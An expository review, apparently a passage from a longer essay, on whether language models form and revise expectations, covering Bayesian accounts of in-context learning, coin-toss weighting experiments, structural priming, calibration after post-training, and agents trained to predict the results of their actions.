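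The evidence from actions and written reasoning can't rule out a signal like the one G. and Lindsey found. The word "solution" in a list of apps may well have briefly raised the surprise signal and made the model less confident about the next few tokens, without affecting its choice of command. Bubic and colleagues say the brain similarly detects and ignores irrelevant errors. Researchers could measure the signal at the word "solution" and then strengthen it. If the agent then investigates, the original signal was too weak. If it carries on as before, the signal probably doesn't reach the part of the process that makes plans.

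Allowing gpt-oss-120b to reason more on Terminal-Bench raised the share of runs in which it used the solution from 11% to 37%. Showing the agent a question when it first saw the file, about whether anything it had observed might be relevant, raised the share further to 53%, although the question didn't mention the file. The model therefore still had the information but often lacked a reason to go back and consider it. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution, even though it improved their work overall. These models are well behind the best ones now available, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that stronger models may do better.

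Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Agents learn from examples in which an expert issues a command and gets roughly the result they wanted, so training rarely rewards noticing anything else. The researchers tried three kinds of additional training to change this, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task, but none made agents more likely to use the solutions.

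## Whether models revise their predictions when new evidence arrives in the context

When an agent lists its apps and ignores a solution that appears among them, it has new information in its context but doesn't change its plans. In conversation, however, models often adjust. If a user says that a program crashed, a chatbot usually writes a different one. Patel pointed to adjustments of this kind when Sutton said that deployed models don't change.

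A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it can adjust only through in-context learning. For instance, a model that has just read three worked problems will often solve a fourth that it would otherwise get wrong. Almost any new text changes a model's predictions, so we need to ask whether they change in the right direction and by the right amount.

### How far a coin toss should move a prediction

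For most evidence, nobody can say exactly what the right amount is. Coin tosses are an exception. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the observer should give heads on the next toss a probability of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This prediction is the share of heads after adding one extra head and one extra tail to the observed tosses. One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty gives 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. But one more head raises the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

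We can rewrite the formula to show the change that each toss makes. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let n be the number of tosses before this one. Then

new p = old p + (x − old p) / (n + 3)

The part in brackets is the error in the old prediction. After two tosses, the observer moves their prediction a fifth of the way towards the next outcome, and after forty tosses only a forty-third of the way. So the ideal observer behaves like someone who corrects their errors in smaller and smaller steps. But the observer doesn't need to calculate an error, because keeping a count of heads and tosses gives the same predictions. This makes it hard to tell from a model's predictions alone whether anything inside it computes an error.

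### Two explanations of in-context learning

In 2021, Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. A model is pre-trained on many kinds of text, and it predicts better if it can infer which kind it is processing. The examples in a prompt help it make the same sort of inference.

Suppose a list begins "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo". This could be a list of capitals or of largest cities, and a model might give each possibility a probability of 0.5. The next entry is "Australia: Canberra", which has a probability of, say, 0.98 in a list of capitals and 0.02 in a list of largest cities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is a list of capitals rises to 0.98, so after "Turkey:" the model should expect Ankara and not Istanbul. The model learned both cities' names in pre-training, and the examples only helped it work out which was relevant.

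Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2022. They showed that attention, which draws on earlier positions, can do the same arithmetic as a step of gradient descent. Take two examples, in which an input of 1 goes with an answer of 2 and an input of 2 goes with an answer of 4. A very small model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0, so it predicts 0 both times and its errors are 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises the weight by

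0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

For a new input of 3, the small model now predicts 3. (The right answer is 6, and further steps would bring it to 4.5, then 5.25, and so on.)

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without changing any weight. It multiplies each earlier answer by the product of the old input and the new one, and adds up the results:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

A network with fixed weights can therefore act as if it had trained a small model on the examples in its context, but this doesn't establish that language models do so. The two explanations also overlap, since the Bayesian formula for a coin is itself a way of correcting errors.

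### Predictions that change without evidence

If a model were exactly Bayesian, observations it generated from its own predictions should not change those predictions on average. An observer who has seen two heads in three tosses gives heads a probability of 0.6. Suppose they imagine the next toss using that probability. Imagining heads would raise their prediction to 0.67, and imagining tails would lower it to 0.50. The average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60, the same as before. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It applies when the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with tosses of the same coin.

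Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, with a practical use in mind. A drug company halfway through a trial might have a model simulate the results of the remaining patients and use them to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it simulates patients, the decision could depend on which patient it simulates first.

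Falck and colleagues showed models 50 tosses of coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had the models write many continuations. When the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they were 100 tosses long, the models left that range more often. Most of the models also didn't behave like a Bayesian observer when given numbers drawn from a bell curve, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did when given short descriptions of patients. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

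Falck and colleagues have good evidence that in-context learning isn't exactly Bayesian, but an approximately Bayesian model could also fail their test over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each coin toss, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. They make this point themselves, and mostly used short continuations because of it.

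A model that ignored every toss and always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would still satisfy the martingale property. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether models become more certain as the context includes more tosses, which requires them to use the evidence. The models did, but Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 became more certain more slowly than a Bayesian observer would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the context included only a few tosses.

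### Whether surprising sentences have a larger effect

In 2023, Shen and colleagues objected that the demonstrations behind the gradient descent explanation assumed networks trained specifically for in-context learning, while language models train on ordinary text. When they tested real models, in-context learning and gradient descent gave inconsistent results. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, asked more broadly whether ordinary models respond to ordinary sentences as if correcting errors of any kind.

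One test of whether models revise their predictions in context comes from the psychology of language. English speakers can say "The doctor gave the judge a book" or "The doctor gave a book to the judge", and they tend to repeat whichever form they have just encountered. "Give" is more common in the first form, so hearing it in the second is more surprising, and it also has a larger effect on what people say next. Psychologists call this the inverse frequency effect. Learning from errors would explain it, because a more surprising form produces a larger prediction error. If people repeated a form only because it was still active in memory, it shouldn't matter how surprising it had been.

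For each of 22 verbs, Zhou and colleagues calculated how strongly each model preferred one form over the other. They then gave the model a sentence in one form and measured how this changed its preference in a second sentence with a different verb and no shared words. For GPT-2, the size of the change didn't depend on how unusual the form was for the verb. The three versions of Llama 2 showed the predicted pattern, but in most of the comparisons it could have been due to chance.

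GPT-3, the largest model tested, gave clear results when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave a book to him". Its preference for the "to" form was about 18 percentage points higher after a sentence in that form than after one in the other form. Replacing a verb in the first sentence that never takes the "to" form with one that always does would lower that preference by about 8 points, whichever form the first sentence had. Without pronouns, the results pointed in the same direction but weren't statistically clear. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also reports inverse frequency effects in language models.

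Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger models compute an error while they process the first sentence, assuming, as psychologists have, that nothing else could produce the effect. But the coin formula produces something very similar. After one head in ten tosses, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.167. Another head would raise this by 0.064, while a tail would lower it by only 0.013. The unexpected outcome has five times the effect, even if the observer only counts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the size of a revision depends on how unexpected the sentence was, but it doesn't show how the network makes the revision.

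In the later paper *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 2 13B at a verb that came after several sentences in the same form. They then added these activations at the verb of a new sentence with no context. The model began to favour the form used in the earlier sentences, so the activations carried over part of those sentences' effect. But the inverse frequency effect disappeared. Activations from verbs that usually take the "to" form pushed the model more strongly towards that form, when they should have pushed it less strongly.

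They also looked in these activations for something like an error, defined as how often the model expects the "to" form with a verb, minus 1 if the sentence used that form and 0 if it didn't. For a verb the model expects in the "to" form 20% of the time, a sentence in that form gives an error of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. For a verb it expects in that form 90% of the time, the error is only −0.1. They found this quantity in the activations, and changing it shifted the model's preferences much as error correction would predict.

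The model therefore has the components of an error signal, but nobody has shown that the signal causes the inverse frequency effect. Zhou and colleagues took activations from only one word in each sentence. The signal may appear later, so activations from other positions might still reproduce the effect. They also suggest that error correction may require a change in the network's computation, not just an added pattern of activation. According to a mathematical analysis by Dherin and colleagues (2025), part of a context's influence on a network is equivalent to a small, temporary change to its weights, and error correction might happen through such a change.

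### The same prediction with more or less evidence behind it

An observer who has seen one head in two coin tosses and one who has seen twenty in forty make the same prediction, but new tosses should change the second observer's prediction much less. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the content of a belief as the prediction and its weight as the number of new observations it is equivalent to. Both observers' beliefs have a content of 0.5, but their weights are 2 and 40.

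Since the current prediction doesn't reveal the weight, the researchers measured it by adding new evidence. They gave a model some tosses, added m new ones, and compared how much its final prediction depended on each group. Write π for the share of heads in the old evidence and κ for the share in the new tosses. They fitted

final prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

and calculated the weight as

w = m × a / S

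Suppose an ideal observer sees 64 coin tosses and then 16 more. If 75% of the first 64 had been heads instead of 25%, its final prediction would be 0.39 higher. The same change in the last 16 would raise the prediction by only 0.098. The old evidence therefore counts four times as much as the 16 new tosses, which gives it a weight of 4 × 16 = 64 tosses. A model that responded half as strongly to all the evidence would show half of each effect, so its measured weight would also be 64.

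Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They presented the old evidence either as a list of every coin flip or as a count of heads and tails. Both formats contain the same information about the coin, so an ideal observer would treat them identically.

The most direct test used cases where a model gave almost the same answer after a list of 64 tosses as after a summary of 64, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models run locally, the two answers diverged. Four models changed their answers 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after the summary as after the list, while Qwen3.8-27B changed its answers 2.5 times as much after the list. Only Qwen3-32B changed its answers by about the right amount in both cases.

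Even that success depended on the question. The models had to say how likely heads was on the next toss. When the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B gave the summary five times the weight of the list. An ideal observer would have a weight of 64 everywhere in this table:

| Model | List, next toss | Summary, next toss | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
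| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses a weight of 20 to 53 when the tosses were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarized. Suppose the summary gives 32 heads in 64 tosses, and 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads. The correct prediction for the probability of heads is then 0.55. An otherwise ideal predictor would predict 0.65 if it gave the summary a weight of 9, and 0.52 if it gave the summary a weight of 151.

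Larger models weren't more accurate. The average weight was wrong by a factor of 2.1 in the models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 2.5 in the three largest. The kind of mistake changed with size. In the smallest models, a summary of 64 tosses usually had little more weight than a summary of 8. Some of the larger models took account of the number of tosses in the summary, but gave it too much weight.

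The layout of the text also affected how much the models revised their predictions, even though a line break carries no information about a coin. When 16 new tosses appeared on their own line after a list of 64, all three models in which the researchers could measure this revised their predictions too much. When the same tosses continued the old line, Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise its predictions at all, and Qwen3-8B revised them less than half as much as it should have.

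The results also depended on how the researchers measured predictions. They asked the models questions and also measured the probability that a model gave to heads as the next token. Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities followed a list of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully, but the slope for its answers to the question about a hundred tosses was only 0.02. When the prompt stated the coin's probability of heads instead, the slopes were 0.01 for the next token and 0.99 for the answer. Song and colleagues found a similar gap between models' answers and the probabilities they give to words. Evidence can therefore change a model's stated expectation without changing its next-token probabilities, or the other way round.

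### Reading the evidence again

Li and colleagues think that the models keep no running count of the evidence. Each time a model answers, it works out its prediction again from the text, and the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it happens to recover. A different question changes what the model looks for, and so changes that weight.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of coin tosses and, at the end of the list, added the activation pattern that distinguishes lists with many heads from lists with few. This changed the model's prediction about as much as a real difference in the list would have. After 16 new tosses, though, at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42% for a real difference. The inserted change persisted when a passage of the same length about a town library replaced the new tosses, so the tosses had removed it. It seems to have faded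 faster than a real difference because no tosses in the text supported it.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. In one version of the test, it kept about 40% of the inserted change, compared with 29% of a real difference. This may be because most of its layers carry a running state forward from token to token and don't look back at the earlier text, but the evidence comes from only one model. Even so, copying the activations at the last few positions of a 64-toss list into an 8-toss list didn't transfer the long list's weight. The weight of the short list's prediction stayed at about 2, compared with 21 for the long one.

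Letting models reason in writing before they answered had a much larger effect. Three of the models wrote out the counts for the old tosses, added the new ones and calculated a prediction from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a list or as a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight of about 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight of the list. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so reasoning may also explain its result.

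This is strong evidence that the weight of a model's belief depends on how the text presents the evidence. The explanation is less certain, because it rests on the models' behaviour and a few interventions, and nobody has traced how a network recovers the weight from the text. Before running the larger models, Li and colleagues also predicted what would affect the weight and what form the effect would take. Their predictions about what affects the weight held in five of six cases, but their predictions about the form held in only three of eight. Coins are also an unusual subject, chosen because there is a right answer to compare with. A model that misjudges 64 tosses without writing out its reasoning might still respond sensibly when a user says that a meeting has moved to Thursday.

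### Conflicting and irrelevant evidence

In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and school maths questions with different kinds of evidence, and asked the models to state their confidence. Good evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

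On the science questions, good evidence raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 84% and its average confidence from 0.85 to 0.94. Evidence that contradicted the right answer lowered its accuracy to 57%, but its confidence fell only to 0.83. On the maths problems, misleading evidence lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 8% to 2% but raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93. GPT-4o was the only model whose stated confidence fell by a statistically significant amount when the evidence conflicted with the right answer.

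These confidence figures are hard to interpret because they refer to whatever answer the model gave. Suppose a model would have answered "oxygen", but reads a passage arguing for "nitrogen" and answers "nitrogen" with high confidence. The model is wrong, but it did revise its answer in light of the passage. To find out whether the passage lowered its confidence in "oxygen", the researchers would need to measure that confidence with and without the passage.

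The result for irrelevant evidence is clearer. Kim and colleagues gave the models passages that belonged to different questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions fell from 67% to 53%, and its confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. Accuracy fell for both models on all three kinds of question, though the drop was tiny for GPT-4o on trivia. A passage about volcanoes gives no reason to change an answer about the heart, so this is a failure to revise correctly, even though people may also get distracted by irrelevant information, especially if someone presents it as evidence.

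Shanahan required a system to update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence, which should include trusting a good map more than a user's bluff. In a further test by Kim and colleagues, both models were more confident after evidence from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post. Li and colleagues set a harder test with coins. A source that was right 95% or 55% of the time stated the probability of heads, and the model then saw 16 tosses. An ideal observer would trust the less reliable source less from the start, and would disregard either source's claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models, only Qwen3-32B did both. Models therefore have some of the ability Shanahan asked for, but many of those tested have it only in part.

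### Feedback, or just a longer text

When a user writes "No, it was on the sofa" and the model's probability for "sofa" rises, one description is that the model received feedback and revised its prediction, although its weights stayed the same. Another is that nothing about the model changed, because it is a fixed function from text to probabilities and the user's message only made the text longer.

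The second description is true, but it is also true of the ideal observer, whose prediction after every possible sequence is already determined by the formula (k + 1) / (n + 2) before the first toss. A Bayesian revises beliefs by conditioning on the evidence, so we can't object that a model is "only conditioning", but we can test what it conditions on. A list of tosses and a summary of them should have the same effect on a model that responds only to what the text says about the coin, but may have different effects on one that also responds to the wording. By this test, most of the models that Li and colleagues examined respond to both the evidence and the wording when they answer directly, and come much closer to responding only to the evidence when they write out the counts first.

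A second difference is whether the model revises an earlier prediction or works out a new one each time. To test this, researchers can hide part of the text after the model has processed it. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of 64 tosses and then prevented later positions from using the first 48. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the others in view, so its activations for them could have contained a running total, which would have let it manage without the earlier tosses. But its prediction kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight, not much more than the quarter of the list that was still visible. This model, at least, seems to make a new prediction from the longer text rather than revise its earlier one.

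Recalculating a prediction from the whole context may still count as revision. An accountant who recalculates the total from the receipts whenever a new one arrives has changed their estimate just as much as one who adds the new amount to a running total. The difference matters to someone who thinks surprise requires a clash with an earlier state. For them, the evidence from prefilled replies is more relevant than any of the coin results, because Lindsey's experiments with prefilled replies kept the words the same and changed the earlier state.

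Zhou and colleagues found that the size of a model's response depends on its preferences among verbs, but many models probably share these preferences because English speakers do. A stronger test would show the same sentences to two models with different expectations about the same verbs. If each model's changes matched its own expectations better than the other model's, that would suggest that a model's earlier expectations help determine how it revises its predictions.

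Even a perfect revision might not be a change of belief. Wu notes that for Hume, a person can follow an inference inside a supposition without believing the conclusion. Similarly, a model continuing a detective story should treat the butler's guilt as more probable when his glove turns up beside the body, but this wouldn't be a change of belief about a real butler. One way to check for a change of belief would be to see how far the revision spreads, for example whether correcting a model about the time of a meeting also changes its advice about when to leave home, or only the sentence that mentions the time.

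If temporary changes count, these experiments contradict Sutton's claim that a deployed model makes no change when something unexpected happens. A model can change what it predicts next without retaining that change for later. For example, after forty heads in a row, it may give heads a probability close to 1, but in a new session with no record of those tosses, it starts again from its original prediction.

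## What changes when models are trained on the consequences of their own outputs

Changes made by training can last beyond a single session. Developers already score many models on their own answers during post-training, which supplies some of the feedback that Sutton finds missing. If language models can't expect anything because they lack this feedback, adding it should help. Whether it does depends on what the feedback is about, since learning that an answer was good isn't the same as learning that a prediction was true.

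### From predicting text to choosing answers

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples changes nothing on average, as the cat example showed. Reward training adds a grader, which may be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or a program that checks a sum or runs code.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to one question, the grader gives each a reward, and a program calculates

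advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change.

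The difference between a reward and the average looks like a prediction error, but the model never predicted the average. The program works it out after grading all four answers. In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, the system starts with its own estimate of the reward to come. So this kind of training can revise what a model does without the model having predicted how its answer would turn out. (Some other methods do train a value function alongside the model.)

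Reward also changes what the model's output probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use the example of a coin that favours heads. Say it lands heads 70% of the time, and a model gives heads a probability of q. If the model trains on honest reports of the tosses, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. If the model instead earns 1 point for correctly guessing a toss it hasn't seen, its average reward is

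0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

which is highest when q is 1. A model that matches the coin guesses correctly 58% of the time, and one that always says heads does so 70% of the time. The second model may still have an estimate of the coin's bias somewhere inside it, and may even need one to know which side to name, but its output no longer shows it.

Wagner and Abend therefore distinguish how often people write "heads", how often the coin lands heads, and how often a good guesser should say "heads". Pre-training fits a model to the first, and reward training pushes it towards the third. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, so its probability of saying "heads" doesn't reach 1.

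This is a problem for the measure of belief that Hofweber and colleagues proposed, which compares a model's probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing with a claim. A model that considers a claim 75% likely, and has learned to give whichever answer is more often right, should agree every time. The measure would then put its strength of belief at 1 rather than 0.75. On their account, only post-training is likely to give a model beliefs, but it may also stop the measure from working.

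Wagner and Abend raise a similar objection to studies that compare a model's word probabilities with its answers to questions about the same words. They say we shouldn't expect the two to match, because the probabilities estimate a distribution, while answering a question means picking one response. This could explain why a model's answers favor one option more strongly than its probabilities do. It doesn't explain why, in the tests by Song and colleagues, models' answers about which of two sentences was better so often differed from their probabilities, because a model that chooses well should still choose the more probable sentence.

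### Calibration after post-training

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true. To measure this in a model, researchers usually sort its answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, then answers 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 20 right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

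In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence in an answer as the average probability of its tokens. The pre-trained versions each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. Mistral-Nemo-12B's calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 after post-training. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced one of these confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

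Huang and colleagues' results clearly show that post-training increased confident errors, but the size and cause of the increase are less clear. For Qwen3-8B, one comparison shows 35 times as many after post-training, and another shows 10 times as many. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, because even without the chat formatting, confident errors were 4 to 14 times as common as in the pre-trained models. But removing the formatting also eliminated 83% of the confident errors in a Llama model and 59% in Qwen3-8B, so the formatting seems to matter a great deal too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions a related effect, in which tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

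Rewarding only correct answers also makes models overconfident. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems this way, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model's reasoning improved.

Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that such a reward leads a model to put all its probability on a single correct answer. This conclusion is too strong, because any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. Still, the reward never penalises confidence itself. Confidence does no harm on problems the model has mastered, but it becomes a fault when the model is just as confident on new problems and gets them wrong.

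Wagner and Abend find the poor calibration of output probabilities unsurprising, because a model meant to be right should give its best answer every time, even when that answer is uncertain. They think anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than output probability in post-trained models, which supports this advice. Stated confidence still tends to be too high, perhaps because models copy the way people express certainty.

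Developers can also train stated confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that under a right-or-wrong reward, a lucky guess gets as much as a confident correct answer, and an honest refusal to answer gets as little as a mistake. The paper proposes adding calibration to the reward, for example by subtracting the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that claims to be certain gets an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it averages 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, the highest average possible for that answer.

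Ma and colleagues found that two earlier methods that combined the goals in this way improved calibration but somewhat reduced accuracy. They therefore rewarded the parts of each reply separately, the reasoning for reaching the right answer and the stated confidence for matching the results, including the share of the group's answers that were right. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and accuracy was about as good as with ordinary reward training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which tests another method on maths and code, also reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together. It likewise concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, so developers have to train for it.

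This kind of training comes much closer to giving a model an expectation than rewarding correct answers does. A stated confidence of 0.3 is a prediction about how the grader will mark the answer, and a mismatch changes the weights. The stated confidence resembles the value function in Sutton's chess example, which also estimates a chance of success. But it only predicts whether the model's own answer is correct, not what a user will reply or what a website will show.

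### Predicting what an action will bring

An agent's environment gives it much more than a score. If the agent enters an invalid date on a travel website, the site returns an error message, which a model can learn to predict the same way it learned to predict any other text.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train a model on the results of its own actions without a reward. They start with demonstrations in which an expert completes a task. At each step, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, and the researchers carry these out and record what the environment returns. They then train the model to predict each result from the situation and the action, using the ordinary next-token loss. After that, they train it to imitate the expert.

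This extra training beat imitation alone in every test, across three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and eight environments, by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest gain was in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the success rate of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. The training also helped in unfamiliar situations, raising Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1% in versions of ALFWorld, a household text game, that differed from the training tasks.

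In a second method, the model saw the results of the expert's action and of its own alternative, and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt is the right colour but, at $30, exceeds the $20 budget. Training on these explanations raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate in WebShop from 47.3% to 58.2%. When the model explained the expert's choices without seeing any alternatives or their results, training on its explanations lowered the success rate to 25.0%. This is good evidence that seeing the results helped, and not just the practice in giving reasons.

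Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, studied puzzles that are less familiar to language models. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses ice without falling into a hole. Ordinary reward training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on a single attempt at Sokoban from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had settled on a narrow set of moves, which the researchers call exploration collapse.

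Their remedy was to have the model play first, describing the current state of the board and predicting the next one before each move. A program then replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the researchers trained the model on the corrected text. Reward training came afterwards. They also added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the raw picture made of symbols. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a single attempt separate the two changes:

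| Puzzle | Reward training only | With coordinates | With coordinates and prediction training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 25.6% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| FrozenLake | 22.1% | 27.6% | 70.9% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 39.1% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement in Sokoban came from a clearer description of the board, while in FrozenLake nearly all of it came from learning to predict what would happen next. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding accurate predictions during reward training, adapting an earlier method. This worked less well, perhaps because the two goals interfered with each other.

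Predicting the next observation well doesn't always give an agent what it needs. When an agent in a game opens a cupboard, the game may list a dozen objects, none of which matters to the task. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model write three things it believed about the environment and three questions whose answers might affect its next action. A search program collected relevant records of earlier actions and their results. A second language model used these to correct the beliefs and answer the questions, and the researchers trained the agent on the resulting text.

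After reward training, the smaller of the two models succeeded in 83.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.8% for the same model trained to predict next observations. In WebShop the figures were 73.4% and 67.2%. These gains of 6.3 and 6.2 percentage points are the largest over next-observation training in the main comparison. Reward training gained 9.1 and 14.0 points over a model that had neither kind of training.

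Before reward training, learning to predict observations lowered the small model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 12.0% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found consistent gains. The results may differ because Cai and colleagues followed the prediction training with only 32 demonstrations, possibly too few to teach the model how to choose actions. In a further test on four environments, predicting observations raised success on simulated science tasks from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it in the online shop from 94.5% to 83.0%. Task success is therefore an unreliable guide to how well an agent predicts, and researchers who want to know whether it expects something should test its predictions directly.

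### Whether this meets Sutton's demand

Training on next observations fairly directly answers Sutton's objection that a language model doesn't predict how the world will respond to its actions. The model acts, the environment responds, and training compares the response with the probabilities the model assigned to it, then uses the error to update the weights. The transition model in Sutton's design learns the same way.

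The resemblance is closest during training and weakens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues collect the results of actions that the original model proposes, then train on them. Once training has changed how the model acts, nobody checks its predictions about the new actions. After the developers freeze the weights, the agent seems to make no substantive predictions by Sutton's standard, like the robot with frozen weights, although it still gives the same probabilities to the same error messages.

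Pezzulo and colleagues wanted a system to test its own model, but these agents mostly try whatever actions they happen to sample. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that this isn't enough for curiosity. It compares two agents investigating a new material. One thinks of many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The other predicts how each possible experiment would turn out under each hypothesis, runs the one that would best tell them apart, and uses the result to choose the next. This second agent is trying to improve its predictions. Seeking surprise alone wouldn't be a good substitute, because an agent that did so might never stop watching a television showing random static.

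Some systems use predicted observations to decide what to do. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, studied agents in shared workspaces, where trying several plans for real could delete someone's files. Their system simulates each plan instead. Before predicting the result of an action, it looks up relevant records using tools that can read the workspace but not change it. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, the success rate on a set of retail customer service tasks was 49% with one candidate plan and 77% with sixteen.

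These predictions have content, and they affect what the system does before the predicted events occur. This also fits active inference in its narrower sense, in which a system chooses actions based on what it would sense afterwards. But the system can choose a plan without later comparing the simulated result with the real one. Since both results are text, it would be easy to add this comparison and then see whether a failed prediction made the system more careful with the rest of its plan.

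Training agents to predict their next observations might also make them better at noticing unexpected ones. Researchers could test this with the planted solutions that most of Engländer and colleagues' agents ignored. If the training helps, agents trained this way should use the solutions more often than agents trained only to imitate experts. Better results on ordinary tasks wouldn't be enough evidence, because an agent could do well by learning which buttons work and still ignore a file that shouldn't be there.

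### Learning while in use

The most direct reply to Sutton would be a model whose weights keep changing after its release. In test-time training, some of the weights change while the model processes a text. Such a model actually performs the gradient descent step that ordinary attention can only imitate. Titans, a design from Google researchers, does this with a memory network inside the model. The network changes more when it handles an input badly, a signal the researchers call surprise.

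Titans therefore learns from an error that arises during use, without a grader. But the error measures how well the memory can recover one internal description of a token from another description of the same token, not how well the system predicted what would come next. So the design meets Sutton's requirement that a surprising input should change the system, but it is less clear that the input is surprising because it contradicts a prediction.

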